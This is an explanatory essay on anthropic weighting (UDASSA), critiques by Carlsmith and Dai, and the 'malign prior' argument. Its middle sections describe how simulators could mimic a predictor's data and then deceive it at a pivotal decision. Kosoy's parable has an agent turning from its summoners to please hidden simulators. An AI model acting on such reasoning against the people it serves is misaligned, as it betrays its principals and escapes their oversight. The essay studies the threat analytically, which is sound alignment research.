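UDASSA has no trouble here, because addresses get longer as one goes further out. Imagine an endless row of numbered rooms with a copy in each. A standard code for whole numbers uses 1 bit for room 1, 3 bits each for rooms 2 and 3, 5 bits each for rooms 4 to 7, and so on. The copies' shares of the world's weight are then

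½ + 2 × ⅛ + 4 × 1/32 + … = ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

An infinite population has a finite weight, and the first 1,023 rooms hold more than 99.9 per cent of it.

A simulator who wants its simulated agents to carry a lot of weight can therefore run more copies of them or put them somewhere with a short address. Under the counting measure, only the number of copies matters, so the limit is how many simulations a civilization can run. Under UDASSA with addresses like those in H, doubling the number of copies gains one bit, while moving a single copy from an ordinary place to the centre gains 240, so the simulator should look for a landmark before it builds more computers. But a simulated agent may need a longer program to extract than a biological one, because the program has to translate the state of a computer into the state of a mind. If that takes an extra kilobyte, the agent loses about 8,000 bits,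 far more than either method could recover in H. A simulator could keep the loss small by storing the simulated mind in a very simple format. These figures leave out any difference in length between real and simulated worlds.

### Do copies add weight or share it?

Finney held that under the universal distribution "copies count", even exact ones, so making more copies of something always gives it more measure. The sum for H gives the same result, but only because each copy in it has a separate address made of coordinates. A program can also find an agent by searching, and then the copies share a fixed weight. Suppose 150 bits are enough to describe a feature unique to this agent and its copies, plus an instruction to find the first thing that has it. The agent's state then gets a weight of 2^(−1150), whether H contains one copy or a trillion. Picking out one of a trillion copies would take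 another 40 bits, so each copy gets 2^(−1190) and the trillion together get 2^(−1150) again.

The agent's total weight is a sum over all programs, so the program that finds the agent by its coordinates still adds 2^(−1260), but this is tiny next to 2^(−1150). Copies would start to matter only at around 2^150 of them. Whether a simulator gains anything by copying therefore depends on which way of finding an agent takes the fewest bits, and nobody knows which way that is for a real world.

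The same uncertainty affects a puzzle about the size of computers. Suppose a simulated person runs on a computer whose parts are two atoms thick, and someone slices it into two computers, each one atom thick and running the same simulation. If the thick computer counted only once, the slicing would double the person's weight. Christiano could find no sensible moment for that to happen, since each layer might have been able to run alone before the cut, and the halves might stay in contact or occasionally check each other's work afterward. He preferred to say that the thick computer already counts double, which is what UDASSA implies if addresses are coordinates. In H, each layer would have its own program pointing to it, giving 2 × 2^(−1300) = 2^(−1299) in total, and the same two programs would remain after the cut.

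This leads to odd advice. Dai asked Christiano to imagine a prisoner in such a simulation, whose keeper offers a choice between moving to a computer of half the thickness and tossing a coin to decide whether to shut the simulation down. Both options halve the prisoner's expected weight, so they are equally bad under UDASSA with coordinates, yet a prisoner who moved would notice nothing. Finney had accepted similar consequences, pointing out that bigger and slower minds are easier to find, so people who uploaded themselves to small, fast computers might lose so much weight that it would be like running a large risk of death. A mind moved from a brain of 1.3 litres to a chip of one cubic millimetre would take about 20 more bits to locate, which would reduce its weight by a factor of more than a million.

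A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that the location part of the program could instead find the computer at an early time and then follow it. If the computer gets thinner, following it takes almost no extra bits, so the person keeps nearly all their weight. If the computer splits, the program needs one more bit to say which half to follow, so each half gets half of the weight. This keeps Christiano's result that slicing creates no extra weight, and the prisoner need not fear a thinner computer. The proposal's weakness is that nothing shows that a program that follows the computer is shorter than a list of coordinates.

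### Carlsmith's objections

In a 2021 critique of UDASSA, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that it treats identical people unequally for no good reason. He imagines a million copies of a man in numbered white rooms. They have the same thoughts and are equally real, but UDASSA gives the one in room 1 far more weight than the one in room 1,000,000 because his room number is shorter.

Carlsmith turns this into a bet. Someone wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. On the machine he uses, an extra symbol divides the weight by three, so the person is 75 per cent sure of being in room 1. A bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 then looks good, with an expected value of 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70 = $5. But the person takes it in both rooms, and so loses $40 in total every time the setup is run.

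Defenders of UDASSA can answer that the weights measure how much one cares about each copy, not which room anyone will turn out to be in. Carlsmith finds this coherent but ethically dubious. It would mean giving a lollipop to the man in room 1 instead of saving the arm of the man in room 100. Defenders can also answer that infinitely many copies cannot all get equal weight, so any theory that covers them must give some copies more weight than others. That is true, and Carlsmith counts it as the best reason to put up with the inequality, but it doesn't explain why the weights have to be so unequal when there are only two rooms.

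Carlsmith also doubts that anyone can tell what UDASSA implies. Room numbers are only a toy example, and the weights depend on the shortest way of finding each agent on some particular universal machine. In one of his examples, God tosses a coin and creates ten identical people on heads or ninety on tails. The self-indication assumption gives heads a probability of 1/10, and the self-sampling assumption gives it ½. Under UDASSA the answer depends on the finding method, and a program that picks at random from all the people would give the same answer as the self-sampling assumption. An agent could average over its guesses about the shortest method, which would make it treat the people in one world roughly equally. Carlsmith replies that this is guesswork about what the theory implies and makes it easy to arrive at whatever one already believed.

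The division into a world part and a location part is an assumption, because a program might use the same bits for both. For example, it could read the first 300 bits of H's own program as a set of coordinates. If the instruction to do so takes 20 bits, then locating whoever happens to be at those coordinates takes only 20 bits, fewer than locating the copy at the centre, even though nothing in H would make the place look special.

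Finally, Carlsmith asks why we are people at all, if weight goes to whatever is easy to specify. A program that reads bits from a random patch of space, or follows a single particle, seems simpler than one that looks for the contents of a mind. Finney had conceded that his principle seems to suggest one might be a table or the number 3, and he restricted it to things of roughly our nature and complexity. Carlsmith admits that rival theories contain the same unexplained restriction.

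UDASSA offers some protection against choosing the wrong rule. According to *UDASSA*, LessWrong's entry on the view, it can differ from any other rule for sampling observers only by a factor that depends on how complicated the other rule is. If describing a rival rule takes 50 bits, UDASSA gives every agent at least about 2^(−50) of the weight that the rival gives it. As with the choice of machine, though, an updateless agent's observations never correct for this factor.

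### Why Dai gave the view up

Dai had abandoned UDASSA years before Christiano revived it. In a comment on Christiano's *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011), Dai wrote that UDASSA had been his main approach to such questions until he dropped it for updateless decision theory.

Some of the reasons Dai (2007) gives in *against UD+ASSA, part 2* concern the universal distribution. He could not see what would make one universal machine the right one for an objective measure, and he was struck by how small a part of mathematics computation is. He tried replacing programs with descriptions in a formal set theory, so that structures with shorter descriptions would get more weight. But he then had to choose a set theory, and none could describe a device that decides the truth of every statement about sets.

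Dai worried that someone would build UDASSA into an AI, which would then never believe in anything non-computable, whatever it saw. In his story in *is induction unformalizable?*, aliens offer to sell halting oracles in sealed boxes, and an AI programmed with UDASSA forbids the purchase. Finney (2005) agreed in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* that unless we are absolutely certain that such oracles cannot exist, we should not make the universal distribution the foundation of the multiverse. In reply to Dai, the logician Bruno Marchal objected that even Peano arithmetic, a simple formal system for reasoning about whole numbers, can prove that non-computable things exist. But an AI could prove such theorems and still give zero weight to the claim that one of these things is in the aliens' box.

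The other half of Dai's case, in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai 2007), is about sampling. Dai imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded him into a computer and will never let him out. The scientist throws a ten-sided die and, if it shows 0, makes 90 duplicates, bringing the number of copies to 91. He then asks whether the die showed 0, and will support Dai's family financially if the answer is right. All copies run identically, so they give the same answer. Across the ten equally likely results there are 100 copies, 91 of them in the case where the die showed 0, so the sampling assumption gives 0 a probability of 0.91. Dai would still say no, because that answer supports his family in nine universes out of ten.

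A commenter on “UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”, Dai's 2019 repost of the argument, doubted the figure of 0.91. The commenter argued that specifying which duplicate one is takes an extra log₂ 90 bits, about 6.5, which cancels the weight gained from having so many duplicates. On this view, copies share their weight, so the probability of 0 stays at 0.1, which agrees with Dai's choice. Finney, who thought that copies add weight, accepted the 0.91 and also agreed that one should say no. He thought this counted against the thought experiment, since people would ignore the probability even in cases where it was plainly right. Dai answered that there is no reason to calculate a probability we end up ignoring.

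He thinks UDASSA is appealing because nobody has ever been able to copy minds. The weight of a person's experience has therefore always been proportional to the weight of the outcomes they could affect, and either could be used to make decisions. With copying, the two are no longer proportional, and it is the outcomes that one cares about. In *no need for anthropic reasoning* (2001), Dai had suggested instead considering what would happen if all instances of oneself made the same choice. An updateless agent does much the same, so it needs weights only for worlds.

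Stathis Papaioannou objected on the mailing list that Dai's example is lopsided, because the scientist duplicates Dai but not his family. Suppose instead that each copy enjoyed its own prize, worth 1 to that copy. Adding up the copies' prizes, saying yes is worth 0.1 × 91 = 9.1 and saying no is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so an updateless agent that values every copy's prize equally should say yes. If it holds that 91 identical copies matter no more than one, saying yes is worth only 0.1 and it should say no. The number of copies, which Dai had removed from the probabilities, can still affect the decision through what the agent values.

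## Under a simplicity measure, do agents in simple universes gain influence over ours?

Under UDASSA, an agent's weight comes from every program that outputs its state, including programs that generate some other world and find a simulation of the agent there. Any string of data gets weight in the same way. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the inhabitants of other worlds have a motive to produce such strings on purpose, because they could then steer anyone who predicts with the simplicity measure. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out this *malign prior argument* at length, and LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts about it from 2018 to 2025.

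The argument is about predictors, which discard every program that contradicts the data. A predictor that has seen 0101 compares the weight of the programs whose output begins with 01010 to the weight of those whose output begins with 01011. If the second group has three times the weight of the first, the predictor expects a 1 with 75% probability. Whoever controls the surviving programs with the most weight therefore controls the prediction. An updateless agent discards no programs, but it makes the same comparison when it asks how much of the weight of agents with its memories lies in simulations.

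### How another universe can be the shortest route

Suppose the predictor must predict what a certain person will type next. Xu lists four programs that could give the right answer. One simulates the person and their surroundings, one simulates the Earth, and one simulates the universe from its beginning and looks up what the person types. The fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and reads the typing from their simulation.

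The whole universe may take fewer bits to describe than the Earth alone, because it probably started in a simpler state and the simplicity measure ignores the extra running time. But a program that outputs one person's typing must also specify where in the universe to find it, and the bits that do this may make up most of the program's length. A program that simulates another universe instead is the shortest if that universe has simpler laws and its inhabitants have put a copy of the typing somewhere easy to find.

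Xu compares this to an invented programming language in which the programmer has to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is to put a Python program in quotation marks and add a command that runs it. If the invented language had a security feature that Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass it. Similarly, if the shortest program that predicts a person does so by simulating another universe, its predictions depend on what the people there want.

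Agents in simple universes can gain influence over ours only if short programs contain life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off, where a simple rule about neighbouring cells determines each cell's next state. Xu expects evolution to happen in many universes with rules this simple. If conditions are good, creatures with goals will spread and control most of such a universe late in its history. Nobody has seen anything intelligent evolve in the Game of Life, so this is a conjecture.

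A program also needs a rule for which bits to output, such as "print the state of this cell every million steps". Inhabitants who know the laws of their world can work out which of these reading rules are short. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 for each hour in which there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. We could determine its output by moving iron. That program has little weight because it is long, but people in the Game of Life might find much shorter rules, such as ones that read cells near those that were on at the start. They could write to many such places at once, and since weight halves with every extra bit of program length, a few small places could hold most of the influence.

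The agents must then choose what to write. They could look for worlds in which somebody is using the simplicity measure to make an important decision, work out what data that person has seen, and copy it. Because their program's output matches the data so far, the data don't rule it out. When the decision arrives, they write whatever will lead to the outcome they prefer. For example, if the decision is which computer program to run next, they could make a program that serves them look best, or even one that recreates them in the other world.

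Xu argues that a program needs no extra bits to be right for a while and then deceive, because nothing in it specifies when to switch. The program contains only the laws of a world, its starting state and a reading rule, and the people who evolve there come up with the plan to deceive.

### When does an imitation outweigh the original?

The imitators have to choose whose data to copy, and this costs them weight. In the home world H, whose program has 1,000 bits, suppose there is a camera that takes another 300 bits to locate. The honest program for the camera's data has a weight of 2^(−1300). D, the simpler distant world, has a 900-bit program, and suppose that a reading rule its inhabitants can control takes another 100 bits. If they pick a stream of data at random, in proportion to the streams' own weights, their chance of picking this camera is 2^(−1300). The imitation then weighs

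2^(−1000) × 2^(−1300) = 2^(−2300),

which is negligible next to the original.

But D's inhabitants have no reason to copy data on which nothing depends. Suppose that the streams that somebody feeds into the simplicity measure to make an important decision hold 2^(−1100) of the total weight, and that the camera's is one of them. If D's inhabitants choose only among these, their chance of picking the camera is 2^(−1300) / 2^(−1100) = 2^(−200). The imitation now weighs

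2^(−1000) × 2^(−200) = 2^(−1200),

so it outweighs the honest program by a factor of 2^100. If the important streams held 2^(−900) of the weight instead, the imitation would weigh 2^(−1400) and the honest program would win by the same factor. The size of H and the location of the camera cancel out of the comparison. The imitators win if the streams they care about have less weight, taken together, than their own program does.

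Xu tries to estimate the size of the "anthropic update", which is the imitators' narrowing of their targets. The inhabitants of a universe would concentrate on predictors whose reference machine gives that universe a short program. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence. Together these restrictions save the imitators 30 to 40 bits.

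Xu then estimates the length of the imitators' program. In contests for short code, programmers have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the 6-byte version because the imitators can concentrate on machines that favour them, and a friend of his thinks it contains only about 4 bytes of information. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern of 8 by 8 cells and 2 for the reading rule, for a total of about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. His evidence for the pattern's size is that 10 cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever and 12 are enough for one that copies itself in a variant of the game, though neither is close to a pattern that leads to intelligent life.

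Even 10 bytes is 80 bits, which is more than the 30 to 40 that the two restrictions save. The imitators can win only if important decisions are rare for other reasons too. Xu points out that most programs don't simulate universes, most universes have no observers, and few observers will ever use the simplicity measure. He guesses that the data for an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information about all this, so any program that fits the data has at least a million bytes, and the imitators' universe needs no more than a thousand of them.

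This step is the weakest in the calculation, and Xu admits to some "cart-horse issues" with it. The shortest program that produces some data can be much shorter than the data. In H, a 1,300-bit program could produce a megabyte of camera data or more. The calculation should instead use the length of the shortest description of a data stream of the important kind, and nobody has a good estimate of that. It could be more or less than the length of the simplest program that contains intelligent life.

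An honest program might also save bits in the same way as the imitators. It would run all programs on the predictor's reference machine, find the places where somebody uses the simplicity measure for an important decision, and print the data from one of them. Michael Cohen argued in a response to Christiano's post that such a program gets the whole benefit of the anthropic update without ever manipulating the predictor. The two disagree about the lengths of the programs involved, which nobody has written. Christiano thinks that describing the simplicity measure in a program takes many more bits than describing a simple universe whose inhabitants will discover the measure. Cohen doubted this, because an evolved civilization would also have to arrive at the same computation out of the many things it could do.

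### Predictoria and Adversaria

Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) puts the argument in terms of two worlds. In Predictoria, an agent uses the simplicity measure to predict what will happen. In Adversaria, another simple world, a civilization runs many simulations of Predictoria and alters some of them just after an important decision. If the agent thinks it may be in one of these simulations, it has a reason to do what the simulators would approve of.

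Wyeth had rejected the argument in an earlier post, and Dai replied by comparing the lengths of the programs term by term. Dai assumes that both worlds have the same laws, P, that nothing in them is random, and that they differ only in their starting conditions, I_P for Predictoria and I_A for Adversaria. Write K(x | y) for the length of the shortest description of x for somebody who already has y. The program for the real Predictoria, including a pointer to the planet, has length

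K(P) + K(I_P | P) + K(pointer to the planet | …),

and the program for one of the simulations has length

K(P) + K(I_A | P) + K(pointer to the simulation | …).

The laws take the same number of bits to specify in both cases. The starting conditions should take about the same number too, because Adversaria's technology and plans arise from the laws and don't need describing. Dai supposes that each simulation is a physical reconstruction of the planet, with hidden nanobots that can change events at the right moment. A pointer to a reconstructed planet should be about as long as a pointer to the original, and the program needs no extra bits to translate the state of a computer into the state of a world. So one simulation has about as much weight as the real Predictoria, and a trillion simulations have about a trillion times as much.

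Dai adds the condition that worlds like Adversaria must together weigh not much less than worlds like Predictoria. This requires civilizations at Predictoria's stage to have a fair chance of later building such simulations. If only one civilization in a thousand did so, and each of those ran a trillion simulations, the ratio would still be a billion to one.

The factor of a trillion depends on the copies adding weight instead of sharing it. Even if they share it, a single simulation has as much weight as the original in Dai's comparison, which would be enough to affect what the agent should do.

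Wyeth originally objected that the pointers are equally long, so the simulators gain nothing over the real world but still have to evolve and choose to run simulations. He also thought that if a predictor did take simulators seriously, it would be right to, since the simplicity measure is a sound way of forming beliefs. He changed his mind after talking to several people at a conference on agent foundations, especially Sam Eisenstat. They persuaded him that the simplicity measure doesn't assume the data is received by a thinking being. The data might come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the honest program needs extra bits to specify that the sensors belong to a robot or a brain. The program that goes through Adversaria can omit most of those bits, because Adversaria's inhabitants are interested only in beings that make decisions.

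The argument then depends on whether Adversaria's laws take more bits to describe than the pointer from Predictoria to a thinking being. Wyeth isn't sure, but he thinks they can't take many more. Intelligent life spreads throughout Adversaria, so given Adversaria's laws, intelligence takes only a few extra bits to describe, and intelligence is most of what the pointer has to describe. He concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, though he guesses that the simplicity measure is not malign in practice. He also compares the argument to claiming that a thinking being is so much less likely than a rock that a thinking God must have taken a personal interest in creating the being.

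### What the simulators would need

Wyeth lists the conditions the argument needs. Adversaria has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there, because a program that contained a description of intelligence could use it to find the predictor in Predictoria directly. Abram Demski pointed out to him that life also has to evolve fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. The inhabitants have to care a great deal about what happens in worlds they will never see, and they need a lot of computing power. If there are several such civilizations, they may have to coordinate, which could be hard because none of them can compute the simplicity measure, so none can easily reason about the others. Predictoria has to be computable and preferably simple, and its predictor has to be able to work out something about Adversaria.

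Xu had already considered some of these conditions. He replies to the worry about late times that a large number can have a short description, since 2^600 takes hardly more bits to write down than 2^6. The simulators can therefore write at times that are late enough for them to exist and still easy to name. The honest program also needs a starting time, since the camera's data begin at a particular moment in H's history. Another worry is that a reading rule might sample a cell at every step, faster than anyone could calculate what to write. The inhabitants could calculate everything in advance and then broadcast the results quickly, though Xu grants that the physics of some worlds might make it impossible to control such a cell.

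Xu also considers how much computing power the simulators would need. Running time doesn't affect the simplicity measure, but it matters to the simulators because they could use the same computing power for something else they value. Xu thinks they might still find the simulations worthwhile, since most of the computing needed doesn't grow with the number of universes they influence, and there are many. But if predicting somebody's decision requires an exact simulation of their history, it could take too much computing power to be worthwhile. One possible defence is therefore to let precise historical accidents determine the predictor's reference machine. Civilizations would then need a lot of computing power to find out which machine they had to suit, and none would have the large advantage that comes from choosing targets. This defence would not stop civilizations that can easily compute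 exact histories, or that agree among themselves to share the influence.

Civilizations with opposite aims might cancel one another out and, expecting this, not try to influence us. Xu answers that one simple universe may have most of the influence, because weight falls so steeply with length, and that few civilizations will care about any one decision. If a hundred of them were evenly matched, each could try with a probability of 1 per cent, for a penalty of less than 7 bits and a hundredth of the prize on average. This only helps if they all keep to the arrangement without communicating. They might also trade acausally and act together on a compromise.

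Wyeth's own argument against the simulators is that pivotal moments must become rare over time. A simulation in which somebody intervenes needs a pointer to the moment of intervention, and he takes pivotal moments to be those with short descriptions. There are fewer than 2^21 descriptions of 20 bits or less, so at most about one second in 500,000 of the first 2^40 seconds of history (about 35,000 years) can have one. A predictor that keeps seeing moments pass without an intervention should eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind.

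Dai thinks the simulators can avoid this loss. Once a simulation has departed from the original and served its purpose, they can stop it and use the same computers to start a new one from an unaltered copy of Predictoria's present. The number of simulations in which nothing has happened yet then stays the same. But if Wyeth is right that pivotal moments become rarer, the simulators will have fewer chances to use these simulations. Wyeth admits that this would take a long time, because the length of the shortest description of a moment grows very slowly. A predictor might keep fearing an intervention for many years, especially around important decisions, which are the only ones the simulators care about.

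### Can the inhabitants know which output counts?

Cohen doubts that the inhabitants could carry out the plan. He pictures a world-program as a machine that runs the world on its work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape, which it can never read back. The output therefore has no effect on the world, and the inhabitants get no evidence about what the machine is writing. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine with the same world prints a 0. A place that looks special to the inhabitants is no more likely than any other to affect the output.

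The inhabitants can infer only that, if somebody is running them as a predictor, their world's output has matched that person's data so far. Cohen thinks their best plan is then to change nothing, since whatever they have been doing has worked. To show how little they know, he imagines a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might be "print 0", "print 1" or "do nothing". There are 3^80 combinations, so guessing the right one at random carries a penalty of about 127 bits.

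Christiano replied that the inhabitants don't need to know which reading rule is used. They can try many places at once, such as the most energetic events in their universe or the positions of star-sized lumps of matter, and they succeed if a tiny fraction of reading rules picks up one of them. A camera on Earth has no advantage, because only a tiny fraction of the reading rules for our universe outputs its data. If our physics were the Game of Life, the camera's recordings would be an intricate pattern of cells whose movement through the grid takes many bits to describe. Christiano therefore expects more of the weight to go to a signal that a whole civilization has designed to be easy to read than to the camera's data.

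The confusion between 0 and 1 also matters less than it seems to. Suppose the data so far are 0100, and the inhabitants want the predictor to expect a 1 next, so they write 01001. A rule that swaps 0s and 1s prints 10110, which is wrong from the first bit, so the predictor has already discarded that program. In the surviving programs, the signal comes out as the inhabitants intended. They lose one bit of weight because half of the rules swap the symbols, but they don't push the prediction in the wrong direction.

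Cohen replied that goal-directed people don't behave like this. They would have to guess a reading rule that they can't observe and set aside their ordinary concerns in the hope that the guess is right, and each of these choices makes the story less likely. Christiano expects a large and long-lived civilization to spend a tiny part of its resources on this if it cares at all about the result. In his view, it doesn't need to behave irrationally, only to find that trying gives it more influence than not trying. His point that the honest program faces the same difficulty seems right, and it answers the claim that imitation is impossible. It doesn't show how many civilizations would try, and each thousandfold drop in the probability of trying reduces their advantage by about 10 bits.

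### Understanding a predictor without running one

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The simplicity measure is uncomputable, so the inhabitants of a world-program cannot use it or simulate anybody who does. Xu and Christiano describe a search for universes in which somebody uses the measure, but the search must be for people who use a computable substitute. Nobody has shown that the inhabitants' efforts would affect the substitute, or that learning about the substitute would help them affect the measure.

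Suppose the substitute works by running many programs, including the inhabitants' own. To see what it will do, the inhabitants have to simulate a world containing a predictor that simulates their world, where they are building that same simulation. Each level runs slower than the one outside it, because it also has to compute galaxies and other programs that don't matter here. By the time the inhabitants see the simulated predictor use their output, the real moment for writing that output has long passed.

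A sensible substitute for the simplicity measure would also favour fast programs, since waiting for a program to compute a whole universe is impractical. It would therefore give little weight to programs like the one that computes the inhabitants' universe, which is short but extremely slow. Nostalgebraist concludes that such inhabitants can't reason about the simplicity measure well enough to use their influence over it, and that they have no influence over the measures they can reason about, which favour speed.

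One reply compared the inhabitants to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess some of what the government looks for when it decides whom to trust, and some of the other experts' weaknesses, without cloning the government and the panel. Another answer is to describe the substitute more exactly, for example as a procedure that runs every program shorter than some limit for a limited number of steps. As both limits rise, its weights approach those of the simplicity measure. The inhabitants might be able to prove things about such a procedure without running it.

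Another commenter described a way to influence other universes without simulating them. People in our universe could send a rocket to its centre, if it has one, with a plaque saying that the answer to every question is SpongeBob. Anyone elsewhere who simulated our universe and looked at its centre at a certain late time would find the plaque. This shows that crude influence is easy, but the malign prior argument requires more precision, because the imitators have to reproduce someone's data exactly before they can mislead that person. Nostalgebraist accepts that there could be a gap between understanding a predictor and being able to run it, and says that the whole argument depends on how wide the gap is.

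The difficulty is greatest for predictors that people could build. In the running example, D takes 2^600 steps to reach the inhabitants' decision, and H takes only 2^400 to reach the present. A predictor built in H can't run D's program that far, so it will never reach the imitation. It could still infer that somebody in D is imitating its data, but that requires reasoning about simulators instead of simply running programs. The argument is most secure for the ideal measure, which gives D's inhabitants their weight whether or not anybody can compute it.

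### Does it matter?

Charlie Steiner began a 2022 post listed on LessWrong with the intuition that the measure couldn't be particularly malign. On any reference machine, only a few worlds are simple enough to be good manipulators, and they would have to target a far larger number of complicated worlds. He then made what he called wild estimates of the lengths of programs that reproduce a person's observations, which he took to be 80 years of sensory signals at 10 million bits a second, or about 2.5 × 10^16 bits. He compared programs that do this through ordinary physics with programs that do it through a universe of manipulators. To his surprise, he estimated that the programs with manipulators were shorter. His title nevertheless calls this "not a big deal".

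One reason not to worry, which Xu also gives, is that the simplicity measure is so hard to compute. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post added that current AI development isn't heading towards systems with a separate component that works out which universe they are in, and that a system with a good decision theory could ignore the manipulators, as people do. Another commenter thought the argument was still important, both as an extreme case of the common problem of a badly specified prior causing unexpected behaviour and as an illustration of how a search for good predictors can find one with goals of its own. Christiano has also applied much the same argument to neural networks' implicit bias towards some solutions over others.

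The theorems about the simplicity measure are also somewhat reassuring. A predictor that gives probability p to the true outcome loses log₂(1/p) bits. Over all its predictions, a predictor that uses the simplicity measure loses at most about as many bits as the shortest honest program has. A long campaign of deception is therefore impossible. But a predictor that gives the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand loses only about 10 bits, so if the shortest honest program has 1,300 bits, the theorem allows about 130 such mistakes. Commenters on Wyeth's post made the same point about a version of the measure that limits program length and running time. A deceiver that is right about everything else can choose when to be wrong, and one mistake may be enough if the predictor bases an irreversible decision on it.

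The guarantee also assumes that some program on the list generates the data. If the predictor's forecasts affect what happens next, the data depend on something uncomputable, and the theorem doesn't apply. This happens with many of the decisions that would attract imitators, because somebody acts on the forecast.

The argument may not need the simplicity measure. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), considers that part "not particularly load-bearing" and argues instead from the share of resources that civilizations spend on simulations. An agent could also keep the weights and adopt a policy of never giving simulators what they want, which would remove their reason to simulate.

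### Predictors that leave themselves out of the world

In a review of Xu's post, the mathematician and alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects to his treating the problem as a quirk of a strange measure, which penalizing slow programs might fix. She thinks any powerful predictor is at risk if it prefers simple explanations, can reason well enough to work out what kinds of civilization exist in other universes, and is *cartesian*. A cartesian agent's hypotheses are about its own inputs and outputs, as if it were outside the world. Such hypotheses need *bridge rules*, which specify how events in the world become the agent's inputs. The bits for these rules consist of the bits UDASSA uses to specify the agent's location and the bits for reading the agent's state off the matter there.

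Kosoy illustrates this with a story about someone who wakes up without memories in a chalk circle. Seven wizards explain that they have summoned the newcomer, the Holy One, to save their world. The newcomer, who is very intelligent, soon understands the world's laws, but they don't explain why the newcomer is the Holy One instead of a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. Simulators in another universe would explain it, because they would choose to simulate the person whose decisions matter and would put that person's experiences where they are easiest to find. The newcomer concludes that this has happened and sets out to please the simulators instead of the wizards.

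A commenter said that no such argument would ever persuade him to stab his family. Kosoy answered that surgeons cut patients open for their own good, and that people do counterintuitive things because they believe gods will send them to heaven or hell. The commenter also suggested an AI that stops to ask for guidance whenever its motives conflict. Kosoy thinks that such an AI will always be stopped if it stops at every slight conflict, and that the simulators win if it tolerates some conflict, because from a cartesian point of view their hypothesis explains so many bits that the true one does not.

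Kosoy's alternative is *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which changes both how an agent represents uncertainty and what its hypotheses are about. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, gives the example of an agent that receives a bit each day and has a hypothesis about the even-numbered bits but knows nothing about the odd ones. An ordinary Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the odd bits anyway. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps every probability distribution that agrees with its hypothesis and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case among them. It can therefore have true beliefs about part of a world that is too large for it to simulate. Every real predictor lives in such a world, and the simplicity measure avoids the problem only by assuming unlimited computing power.

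Kosoy says on AXRP that agents using the approach behave roughly as functional decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory, recommends in situations like Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the agent's choice and arranged its rewards accordingly. Kosoy and a collaborator have also connected the approach to reinforcement learning theory, in which one can prove bounds on *regret*, the amount an agent loses by not knowing the best policy from the start.

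The physicalist part replaces hypotheses about the agent's inputs with hypotheses about the universe as a whole, including which computations are running in it. The agent knows its own program, so it can ask whether and where the universe runs it. Its values are also about which computations run and what they output, instead of a private stream of data. Hypotheses therefore don't need a bridge rule. In the running example, describing H takes 1,000 bits instead of the 1,300 needed to print the camera's data, and D's inhabitants gain nothing by making their imitation easy to find.

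This removes the simulators' advantage in location, which is the one that persuaded Wyeth, but it isn't clear that it removes the advantage of living in a simpler world. D's program is still 100 bits shorter than H's, so if we weight worlds by simplicity, D gets 2^100 times as much weight. If D's inhabitants run the agent's program, the agent's choices have consequences there, and a physicalist agent would have to take them into account. Since both worlds run its program, the agent wouldn't conclude that it is in D and not in H, but it would still have to decide how much to care about what happens in each.

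In its original form, physicalism also requires an agent to have values under which running an additional computation never makes things worse. Such an agent can't regard a life of suffering as worse than no life at all, so it could not object to simulators for simulating people in pain.

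## Under a speed measure, do cheap simulations come to dominate?

The malign prior argument depends on a measure that doesn't penalize running time, because a civilization in a simple universe may take immensely many steps to evolve, learn its own physics and begin simulating others. Under a speed measure, all of those steps lower the weight of the program that computes that universe. But a speed measure also seems to favour simulations, since computing one person takes far fewer steps than computing a universe.

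Both can be true because "cheap" has two meanings here. A simulation is cheap to compute if its whole program is short and fast, which gives it a high weight under a speed measure. It is cheap to run if it uses few of the simulators' resources, so they can run many copies. A simulation that is cheap to run can still take a great deal of computation, because the program that contains it also has to compute the simulators' universe.

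### Simulations inside other universes

In the earlier example, the honest program for a camera's data had 1,300 bits. D's inhabitants could imitate the data with a total of 1,200 bits, so the imitation got 2^100 times as much weight under the simplicity measure. When the measure includes running time and counts length once, the honest program gets 2^(−1700), because H takes 2^400 steps. The imitation gets 2^(−1800), because D takes 2^600 steps, so the honest program now gets 2^100 times as much weight. D's inhabitants can't change this by writing a more efficient simulation if most of those 2^600 steps go into computing the rest of D.

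The imitation is 100 bits shorter, so it can run up to 2^100 times as long as the honest program, or 2^500 steps, before its weight falls below the honest program's. Under Schmidhuber's prior, which counts length twice, the limit is 2^600 steps. D takes exactly that many, so the two programs have equal weight.

Simulators in a faster universe could do better. Suppose a small universe, E, has a 950-bit program and its inhabitants evolve within 2^200 steps. The reading rule and the choice of target add 300 bits, as they did for D, for a total of 1,250. If E's inhabitants simulate the whole of H to find out what the camera records, E's program has to compute all of E for as long as their computers run. Suppose this takes 2^100 steps for each step of H. If they can instead work out the recording by reasoning and a cut-down simulation, the program needs only about 2^200 steps.

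| Source of the camera's data | Bits | Steps | Simplicity measure | Speed measure, length counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real camera in H | 1,300 | 2^400 | 2^(−1300) | 2^(−1700) |
| Imitation in D | 1,200 | 2^600 | 2^(−1200) | 2^(−1800) |
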